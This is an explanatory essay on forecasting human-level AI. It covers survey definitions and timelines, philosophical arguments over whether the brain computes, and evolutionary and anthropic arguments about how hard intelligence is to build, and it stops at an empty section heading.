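# Whether human-level AI is decades or centuries away, and what the brain can tell us about it

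## What is being predicted, and why the brain comes into it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many writers call human-level AI, is AI that could do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers, companies and governments try to predict when it will arrive, and their forecasts range from next year to several centuries from now.

The human brain comes into the argument because it is the one thing everybody agrees has general intelligence. It is a physical object that processes information, so many people conclude that engineers could in principle copy it or match what it does, and that AGI is therefore only a matter of time. Others reply that the brain shows at most that AGI is possible, and that comparing computers with brains makes AGI look closer than it is.

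### Possible, built, and by when

People often run three questions together. Is human-level AI possible at all? Will anybody build it? And when?

Whether human-level AI is possible is a question for physics, mathematics and philosophy. If it were impossible, the other two questions would not arise. Knowing that it is possible settles much less, because the laws of nature permit many machines that nobody will ever build.

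Whether anyone builds AGI depends on what people do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that another "AI winter", a period of years when research slows down, could result from a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, or regulation. Any of these could delay AGI for a long time without making it impossible.

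Forecasts of when human-level AI will be built usually rest on an assumption about the conditions for building it, which readers easily miss. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a poll of 2,778 AI researchers, asked respondents in one of its main questions to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". A researcher who thought a world war likely in the 2030s was supposed to leave it out of the forecast. Without that assumption, the expected date would presumably be later.

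### What would count as human-level

There is no agreed definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that some commentators deny that anyone can ever reach it, while Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's top engineers. She and the deniers very likely mean different things by the term. Many definitions come from companies that sell AI models, and those companies tend to define AGI around what their own models do best.

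The phrase "human-level" has no fixed reference point. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ enormously in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools, and that nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, how to combine scores across them, or how much time and money the human and the machine may each spend. This is a fair objection to the phrase as a theoretical term, but it matters less for forecasting, because a forecaster can specify which humans, which tasks and what cost.

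Forecasters define AGI in quite different ways, so two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Sarma and colleagues collect the main definitions. The standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work", while some forecasting models use the level of the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Another approach divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and uses psychologists' tests for people to score AI against a well-educated adult. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

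The AI Impacts surveys avoid the term and use two of their own. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define them as follows:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines, with no human help, can do every task to a higher standard than human workers and at a lower cost.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

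Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both concern whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. They are also demanding enough to rule out machines that many people would call AGI, such as one that matched a good lawyer, programmer and biologist but cost twice as much as they do.

In principle, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But the researchers' combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116.

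The two questions went to different random samples of the same profession, so no individual need have contradicted themselves, but a 69-year gap between the groups is very large. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why it exists. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume undisrupted science. The people asked about FAOL had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think of the difficulties. In the 2024 preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add two more guesses: respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have answered about adoption despite the instructions. None of these explanations is about AI itself, and most of the difference between "a few decades" and "about a century" in this survey seems to come from the wording.

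Forecasts can also be ambiguous about which stage they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when people use it widely, and when it changes the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after the first factories switched to electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the lag may well be shorter this time, though nobody knows by how much.

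### How to read a timeline

In this field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive. The best ones give the probability that it will arrive by each date. On a graph, these probabilities form a rising curve, and the median is the year in which the curve crosses 50%. The median alone doesn't show how steep the curve is. Someone whose median is 2050 can consistently believe that there is a 15% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 15% chance that it still won't have arrived by 2150.

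In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the HLMI forecast as 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110. A newspaper report of "2047" would leave out the one-in-five chance that HLMI arrives by 2031 and the equal chance that it has not arrived by 2110. Adamczewski recommends giving at least two points on the curve instead of the median alone.

The curve is lopsided, as timelines usually are, because the earliest possible date is today and the latest has no limit. The single most likely year therefore comes before the median, which has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI appears within a few years. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they wrote the scenario and that their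 medians were somewhat later.

A timeline also has to allow for the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, or doesn't arrive in the period asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that allowed for this with two questions. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, it asked its panel of experts how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80%. It then asked what year this would happen, if it did. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

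It would be easy to report this as "experts give even odds of AGI by 2050", which is wrong. The 2050 figure applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI comes this century. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. By the same sum it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the point of even odds falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate questions.)

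Finally, a combined curve can hide how much respondents disagree. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. The average falls between the two, and few respondents would give it as their own estimate.

By late 2026, serious people were defending forecasts of years, decades and centuries for human-level AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI beyond any human expert, was most of a decade away or more. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should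 do next* (2026), Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. Under most definitions, AGI is no harder than any of these targets, so these forecasters presumably expect it at least as soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel represents the view that human-level AI is decades away. In Adamczewski's tabulation of AI Impacts' survey, about 15% of the researchers asked when FAOL would reach even odds gave a date 200 or more years away. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* also notes that the HLMI answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years. Those answers date from October 2023, before the progress of the following three years. Some of the researchers would surely answer differently now, which is a reason to discount the 15% figure, though any argument behind it still needs an answer.

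### The brain as an example

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives pulses from other neurons, and when enough of them arrive close together, it fires an electrical pulse of its own. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is a large part of how brains learn. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and, by common estimates, around 100 trillion synapses or more.

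An artificial neural network is a mathematical model loosely based on this arrangement. Each unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by weights, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the total, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights correspond to synapse strengths. Training means running the network on examples, measuring its error, slightly adjusting every weight to reduce that error, and repeating these steps an enormous number of times. Today's large AI models are networks of this kind. They leave out nearly everything else about a neuron, including its chemistry, its shape and, in most cases, the timing of its pulses.

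People who think human-level AI is only a matter of time start from the fact that the brain is an ordinary physical object. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on about 20 watts, and obeys the same physics and chemistry as everything else. Evolution produced it without foresight. Matter can therefore be arranged to produce general intelligence without anything from outside nature. Engineers have a working example to study and strong reasons to try, so on this view it would be strange if they never succeeded. The usual comparison is with flight, because birds proved that something heavier than air could fly before people managed it.

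Skeptics can accept nearly all of this and still object to the conclusion. The fact that matter can be intelligent does not show that a digital computer can be. Even if a computer can be intelligent, it does not follow that anyone knows how to program or train one to be, or soon will. People had watched birds fly throughout history, but nobody could have worked out from this that the first powered airplane would fly in 1903. By the end of the 1930s, physicists understood how fusion powers the Sun, but more than eighty years later engineers were still trying to build a fusion power plant.

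Skeptics also object to calling the brain a computer, because it suggests that we understand the program the brain runs, and we don't. Nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters to its intelligence. Matching a brain would be a far larger problem if the chemistry inside each cell matters too than if the strengths of the synapses explain nearly everything. The comparison also tends to leave out the body and the years of upbringing that a person's abilities depend on.

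The skeptics are right that proving human-level AI is possible doesn't show when it will arrive. But it is harder to argue for a long timeline from their point about ignorance. If nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters, very little of it may matter, so the uncertainty widens the forecast toward early dates as well as late ones. AGI also doesn't have to wait for neuroscience. The builders of current AI systems took a rough idea from the brain decades ago and have mostly gone their own way since, much as aircraft designers dispensed with flapping wings. The "only the date is open" view applies to computers only if a brain is intelligent because of the information it processes, rather than because of something else about living tissue.

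## The argument that the brain is an information processor

The popular argument that human-level AI is only a matter of time starts from the claim that intelligence is information processing. Critics have disputed that claim for more than sixty years, often by arguing that brains are not computers. Many may be right about brains, but AI could still be possible, because the argument for it can rest on a weaker claim than its supporters usually make.

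### Two versions of the argument

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk with more than six million views on the TED website, told doubters that they had to find fault with at least one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence comes from information processing in physical systems.
2. People will go on improving their intelligent machines.
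3. Human beings are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence.

If all three hold, Harris argued, people will eventually build machines more intelligent than themselves. For the first assumption, he pointed to machines that already outdo people at narrow tasks, and to the brain, which is made of atoms and has general intelligence. For the second, he argued that intelligence is so valuable, for example in curing cancer and Alzheimer's disease, that people will keep improving their machines unless something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact permanently stops them. The argument for human-level AI doesn't need the third assumption, which matters only for superintelligence.

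Harris gave no date. He said that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", however slow. Some researchers say that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, so nobody needs to worry yet. Harris replied that this doesn't follow, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely. His point about safety is reasonable and compatible with a wait of a century.

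The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out a tighter version, which he called the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless something stops people from using this ability.

Chalmers defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He defines a machine as any complex system whose parts obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways, which includes a kidney. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to get roughly the same patterns of behavior. The things that might stop people include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. "Before long" means within centuries.

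Chalmers chose centuries to be cautious; many of the writers he was discussing had predicted decades. In *When Is “Soon”?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson remarked that Chalmers seemed to have taken his inspiration from scenarios in which a machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Chalmers's argument, however, allows several hundred years for the first human-level machine.

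Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He based both estimates on the history of AI rather than on the emulation argument. He took that history to suggest that the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He wrote this two years before deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and his remark about algorithms now looks mistaken.

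### Where the idea comes from

Both arguments use the mathematician Alan Turing's concept of computation. In 1936 he described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. He proved that one such machine could imitate any other, given the other machine's rules on its tape. What such a machine computes doesn't depend on whether its parts are gears, valves or transistors, so it was natural to ask whether they could also be cells.

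In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a way for brain cells to compute. They treated a neuron as a switch that either fires or doesn't, depending on which of its inputs are firing. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs fire computes "A and B", and one that fires when either input does computes "A or B". An input that blocks firing supplies "not". A large enough network of these switches can compute any function in elementary logic, because every such function can be built from these three operations. The artificial neurons in today's AI models descend from McCulloch and Pitts's model.

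Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence also suggested that minds might be like a pile of nuclear fuel, in which little happens below a critical size but a chain reaction grows above it. Existing machines would be below the critical size, and a complicated enough machine might start to have ideas of its own. The philosopher J. R. Lucas discusses this idea in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961).

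The mathematician John von Neumann compared brains with computers part by part in a book published in 1958. He called the working of the nervous system "prima facie digital", meaning digital at first sight. This was a qualified claim, although the psychologist Robert Epstein describes it as a flat statement in his 2016 essay *The empty brain*. Epstein also reports that von Neumann acknowledged how little anybody knew about the brain's role in reasoning and memory.

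### Three claims about the brain

People who say that the brain processes information may mean any of three things:

- The simulation claim is that a computer could calculate what a brain does, closely enough to behave as intelligently as the brain.
- The computation claim is that the brain itself computes, and that this is what makes it intelligent.
- The resemblance claim is that the brain works much like present-day computers or AI models.

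The simulation claim can be true when the other two are false. The theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, gives the example of the solar system. Planets move according to laws, and astronomers can calculate where they will be, but a planet does not carry out computational steps to get there. A brain might similarly be possible to simulate without itself computing. Or it might compute, but in a way unlike any existing chip or neural network.

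In the psychologist Steven Pinker's version of the computation claim, knowledge consists of patterns in matter or energy that correspond to facts about the world. Reasoning consists of physical operations that transform these patterns while preserving the correspondence. A system has a purpose when the difference between how things are and a goal controls its actions. On this view, brains are just the most familiar systems that work this way.

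Harris's first assumption is the computation claim, but his evidence, that brains consist of atoms and are intelligent, doesn't establish it. Stomachs also consist of atoms, and we don't conclude from this that digestion is computation. Chalmers needs only the simulation claim. Neither of them needs the resemblance claim, though people who compare the size of an AI model with that of a brain often rely on some form of it.

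The simulation claim is enough to show that human-level AI is possible. Suppose a computer calculates, moment by moment, how a mathematician's brain would respond to a problem, and prints what she would have written. If she would have written a correct proof, the computer prints one, whether or not her brain was "computing" in any deep sense. Simulated rain doesn't make anything wet, but a proof, a diagnosis or a legal opinion is just as useful when it comes from a simulation, and intellectual work mostly consists of producing things like these.

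Something can be possible in this sense and still be impractical. Chalmers supports his second premise partly by arguing that a computer can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate any machine. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms. Simulations of molecules typically advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so one second of brain activity would take 10¹⁵ steps. Even at one operation per atom per step, which is far too few, the simulation would require 10⁴¹ operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about three million billion years to simulate that one second.

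Nobody proposes to emulate a brain atom by atom, and a practical emulation would have to leave out nearly all of that detail. How much it can leave out affects when emulation might arrive, but not whether it is possible in principle.

Some object that the brain isn't wholly mechanical because something nonphysical helps produce its behavior. This would defeat even the simulation claim. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for it, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Most critics of the argument think the brain is physical and object on other grounds.

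### Gödel's theorem

Lucas thought he could prove that no machine is equivalent to a mind. His argument uses a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if nobody can use it to derive both a statement and its denial.

For any consistent formal system S that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G, written in the language of arithmetic, that amounts to "S cannot prove G". If S could prove G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, because checking a proof is a mechanical task that S can represent in arithmetic. But that would be proving the denial of G, and a consistent system can't prove both a sentence and its denial. So S cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is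 true.

Lucas applied this to machines. A machine has a finite number of parts and kinds of operation, so someone with enough time and paper could write down a formal system that matches it. If that system is consistent, there is a sentence G that the machine can never prove. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so a mind can do something that the machine can't. Engineers could add G to the machine's axioms, but the result would be a different machine with its own unprovable sentence. The same would be true if they gave the machine a rule for adding such sentences forever.

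Turing had already answered a similar objection in 1950. He pointed out that every person gets some questions wrong too, and that beating one machine on one question does not mean beating all machines. Lucas replied that he was arguing that minds are different from machines, not superior to them, and that one question, even a trivial one, is enough to show this.

His argument has a more serious weakness. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if S is consistent, then G is true. If S describes a person's own mind, that person can see that G is true only by knowing that their own reasoning is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they can't prove theirs.

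Jason Megill reviews this objection and several others in *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that people may be inconsistent machines, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would assert anything, and people don't. But a person's beliefs could contain a contradiction so deep that the person never reasons from it.

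Paul Benacerraf objected that the formal system matching a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write out its Gödel sentence. People would then be machines that can't understand their own specification. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, he misses a truth that everyone else can see. Nobody would conclude from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

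The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. F must then be sound, and so must F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this sentence, even though it is supposed to describe everything she can do. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no such F exists.

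Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the assumption that the mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, pointed to Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map, which contained an error nobody found until 1890. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions have to be sound. McDermott found this too vague. He has a point, since many mathematicians presumably regarded Kempe's proof as unassailable for eleven years.

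Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems of a certain type are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel privately rejected the second possibility, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

Even if Lucas were right, machines could still do the work that people do. He granted that engineers might build machines that outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and that the questions they fail on are "rather niggling". He also took up Turing's idea about critical size. If someone built a system so complicated that nobody could predict it from its parts, and it could answer Gödel's question, Lucas would have called it a mind rather than a machine, but a forecaster would still count it as AGI.

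Penrose's position matters more for timing. He holds that mathematical understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. If so, the simulation claim is false for ordinary computers. Chalmers replies that engineers could build devices that use the same processes, but they would have to discover the physics and then invent the hardware, which could take centuries. Penrose seems unlikely to be right. His main reason for expecting such physics is the Gödel argument, and critics such as S. A. Klein doubt that delicate quantum effects could influence neurons in anything as warm and floppy as a brain.

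### Understanding and skill

The philosopher John Searle accepted, for the sake of argument, that a computer might behave exactly like a person. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker would accept, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so even a perfect simulation of a mind need not understand anything.

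The usual reply is that the man is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes might understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this, but a forecaster doesn't need the answer, because the man's replies are good either way. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence only by outward behavior, and remarks that systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they were "truly" intelligent. He treats a similar objection from the philosopher Ned Block the same way. This approach is the right one here, because common definitions of AGI refer to tasks and costs. It leaves open whether a machine that understands nothing could keep giving good answers to problems that nobody foresaw, but engineers can test that.

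Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that human abilities don't consist of following explicit rules. An experienced driver brakes using practical skill, not a list of facts about braking, and she acquired that skill with a body, in real situations, among other people. Dreyfus was criticizing the main approach to AI at the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules as symbols, and he was largely right about its limits.

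Chalmers points out that this doesn't apply to other kinds of machine. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works below the level of symbols, as neural networks do, and people can build neural networks. Current AI models learn most of their abilities from examples rather than from rules someone wrote out. The point about bodies is stronger. If some kinds of judgment depend on years of handling objects and living among people, developers may have to supply robots, simulated worlds or recorded data that can substitute for that experience. This could delay AGI, especially under definitions that include physical work, but engineers can give a machine a body.

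### Whether the brain is a computer

Epstein, the bluntest critic of the claim that the brain computes, says people are not born with data, rules, memories or programs and never develop them. He notes that earlier writers compared the mind to fluids under pressure, then to clockwork, then to the telegraph, and he expects the comparison to computers to be abandoned too. He thinks people accept the claim because they see that computers process information and can behave intelligently, and wrongly conclude that everything that behaves intelligently must process information.

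The inference is bad, but Harris and Chalmers reason from the physical nature of the brain instead. One comparison in a long series could also be better than those before it.

Epstein's essay cites a classroom exercise in which a student draws a dollar bill from memory, then draws one while looking at it. The first drawing is far worse, and Epstein concludes that her brain contains no stored representation of a dollar bill. A more modest conclusion is that it stores a poor one. He agrees that seeing dollar bills had changed her brain, and that otherwise her first drawing would probably not have resembled the second at all. Most scientists would describe such a lasting change as stored information. Nautilus' *Yes, Your Brain Does Process Information* (2016), a reply to Epstein, describes it as plausible enough that brains, immune systems and genomes all process information, though it seems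 hard to say clearly what information is.

His baseball example is better. A fielder could in theory catch a ball by estimating its speed and angle and calculating its path. Michael McBeath and colleagues found in 1995 that a fielder can use a much simpler method, running so that the ball seems to follow a straight line against the background. Epstein calls this "completely free of computations". Yet an engineer could give a robot the same method, with a camera to detect when the ball drifts off the line and motors to correct for it, and the robot could catch the ball whether or not this counts as computation.

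Epstein also argues against emulation directly. He says that even a complete snapshot of the brain's neurons would mean nothing outside the body, and might be useless without knowing the owner's whole life history. But engineers could simulate a body as well, or connect the emulation to a robot. And if a brain is physical, its past can affect what it does now only through traces in its present state, its body or its surroundings. Epstein's stronger point is that the snapshot might have to include details such as the strength of every connection and the states of more than 1,000 proteins at each one. If he's right about this, emulation will take longer.

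In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) makes a more careful objection. Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "codes for" the position of a sound, for example, when its firing varies with that position. Brette disputes that this explains how the brain works. An experimenter can match pulses to positions because she observes both, but the rest of the brain receives only the pulses and has no codebook for interpreting them. His central charge, quoted by the philosopher Corey Maley and a colleague in *Commentary on Brette*, is that the coding metaphor is "disconnected from the causal structure of the brain".

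In his 2022 article, Brette discussed the word "computer". Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who research neuroscience and AI, had defined a computer as physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function. Networks of artificial neurons can do this, and real neurons can presumably do at least as much, so the brain is literally a computer by this definition. Richards and Lillicrap agreed that the brain plainly isn't a computer if the word means something that works like a laptop, and they concluded that the long-running dispute was about words.

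Brette answered that their definition is too broad. Someone could use a large enough pile of electronic components to build a device that computes any function, but that doesn't make the pile a computer. In his view, a computer must be able to carry out instructions that a user gives it, and nobody can program a brain in this sense. A cat can't reprogram itself to play chess, even if an imaginary surgeon could rewire its neurons so that it played.

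Brette still holds this position. An excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (Brette, 2026) cites the neuroscientist David Marr, who also thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification but was content to call it an information-processing device. *Brains beyond computers* (Brette, 2026) adds that someone makes a machine for a purpose, whereas nobody engineered living organisms, and that this makes a considerable difference to how neurons work.

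These are disagreements about how to study the brain, and Brette is right that it matters what scientists mean by "computation". But he accepts that a computer can simulate at least single neurons, as the emulation argument requires. His example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. A computer can simulate the neuron by solving these equations in small steps, although the neuron itself takes no such steps. His point about artifacts is also compatible with Chalmers's first premise, because Chalmers calls anything with lawfully interacting parts a machine, whether or not someone built it.

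Some AI researchers agree with Brette that coding is not enough. In a reply titled *Is coding a relevant metaphor for building AI?*, Santoro, Hill, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) call coding an insufficient guide for building AI that learns to pursue goals in a complex, changing environment, and take this as a reason to look for better guides.

### Analog signals and chaos

Digital computers work with discrete values, while many quantities in the brain, such as voltages and chemical concentrations, vary continuously. The psychologist Gary Marcus writes in his New York Times article *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* that nobody really knows whether brains are analog, digital or a mixture.

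Even if brains are analog, a digital computer can approximate a continuous quantity to any desired precision, and noise limits how much precision is needed. If random fluctuations in a signal amount to about 1% of its range, other cells can distinguish at most about 100 levels at any moment. Seven bits can represent 128 levels, so additional bits would mostly record noise.

Chaos looks like a bigger problem for this argument. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. An initial error ε becomes roughly ε × e^(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore keeps the prediction accurate for only a fixed amount of extra time. If the brain is chaotic, nobody will ever predict exactly what a particular person will be thinking next week.

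Human-level AI doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular brain will do. Weather is chaotic too, and a good computer model can produce realistic weather for an imaginary July without predicting whether it will rain on a given afternoon. Chalmers requires an emulation only to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior. Brains also have to cope with random disturbances, and a mathematician can still do mathematics after a cup of coffee has altered the timing of millions of her nerve impulses. Chaos would be a problem only if intelligence depended on details too fine for any practical simulation to include, and a system that depended on such details would have trouble working despite its own noise.

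### From "possible" to "within decades"

The objections leave the possibility of human-level AI in good shape. A date needs something more. Let D be the distance between today's machines and human-level AI, in whatever units measure progress, and let r be the average progress per year. AGI then arrives in D/r years. Anyone who wants to conclude that it will arrive within 30 years has to add a premise:

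*Machines will improve by at least D/30 per year, on average, until they reach the human level.*

Harris's assumptions don't specify the distance to AGI (D) or the rate of progress toward it (r). If D is 100 units, AGI arrives in a decade at 10 units a year, in a century at 1 unit a year, and in a millennium at a tenth of a unit a year. All three rates are consistent with his assumptions.

His assumptions don't guarantee that AGI will ever arrive. Suppose human level is 100 units, and machines advance 40 units in the first decade, 20 in the second, and half as much in each later decade as in the one before. They improve forever, but their total never exceeds 80. The brain is proof that some arrangement of matter can reach 100, but not that people will get there by improving the machines they have. So "any progress is enough" holds only if the gains don't shrink too quickly.

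Chalmers avoids this mistake by including "before long" in his second premise as well as his conclusion. His argument would be just as valid if he had written "within decades" instead of "within centuries", but he would have needed evidence that people will be able to emulate a brain within decades. He gives two reasons for the premise. The first is that computers can simulate physics as closely as anyone likes, which doesn't show when people will be able to emulate a brain. The second is that scientists are gradually learning more about biological machines and getting better at simulating them, with no limit in sight. This is evidence of progress, but not of how fast it will be. His companion argument, that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did, also includes "before long" in its second premise.

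Skeptics who expect a long wait also have to assume that building human-level AI requires understanding the brain first. Epstein reports that the Nobel Prize-winning neuroscientist Eric Kandel expected it to take a hundred years to understand how human memory works, and that another neuroscientist, Kenneth Miller, has suggested it will take "centuries" just to work out basic neuronal connectivity. Both estimates are about understanding the brain, and AI developers have gone ahead without that understanding.

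## Theoretical arguments about how hard general intelligence is to build

Natural selection produced the human brain without anyone understanding how brains work. Many optimists take this as evidence that general intelligence can't be very hard to produce. Some skeptics accept that the brain computes but claim to have proved mathematically that nobody can build its equal in practice. Others think no mathematics could ever describe the brain well enough.

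### The argument from evolution

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that if evolution produced intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to produce it too. Random mutations tend to spread if they help organisms leave offspring, but they can't spread on the strength of benefits that will only come much later. Engineers can plan ahead, borrow designs and quickly abandon bad ideas. Chalmers later gave a similar argument.

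Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out its steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it is not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

In another version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on a computer by testing a population of programs, keeping the best, mutating them and repeating. This replaces steps 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating all the nervous systems involved would be out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at the usual pace. Engineers could skip much of this computation, since a lot of natural selection went into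 things other than intelligence, like immune systems. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, so they put more weight on the general argument about difficulty.

Step 3 needs support from outside the argument, because evolution's record is not evidence of how clever engineers are. Someone confident enough in engineers wouldn't need to mention evolution. Step 2 has a less obvious problem.

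### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them produces it. Even in the second case, intelligence would still appear somewhere if the universe is big enough. Its inhabitants would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would in the first case, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to notice its absence.

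People would find that they had evolved whether intelligence was easy or hard to evolve. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Similarly, someone who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

How far this undermines step 2 depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. The question is what probability you should then assign to heads.

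- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from everyone in some group, here all the people God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails. Heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101.
- The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for there being many observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number cancels this out, leaving even odds.

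The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the evolutionary argument. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes the hypothesis that it does 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more likely. Biological evidence favoring the other hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would hardly matter. But a forecaster would be unwise to rely on SIA. It seems suspicious to learn so much about biology from so little evidence, and SIA also implies that anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like themselves exist should be certain that they do.

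Under SSA with a reference group such as "all evolved intelligent beings", the fact that humans evolved doesn't favor either hypothesis. Evidence has to come from features of life on Earth that intelligent observers would not automatically find.

### Crows, octopuses and the timing of evolution

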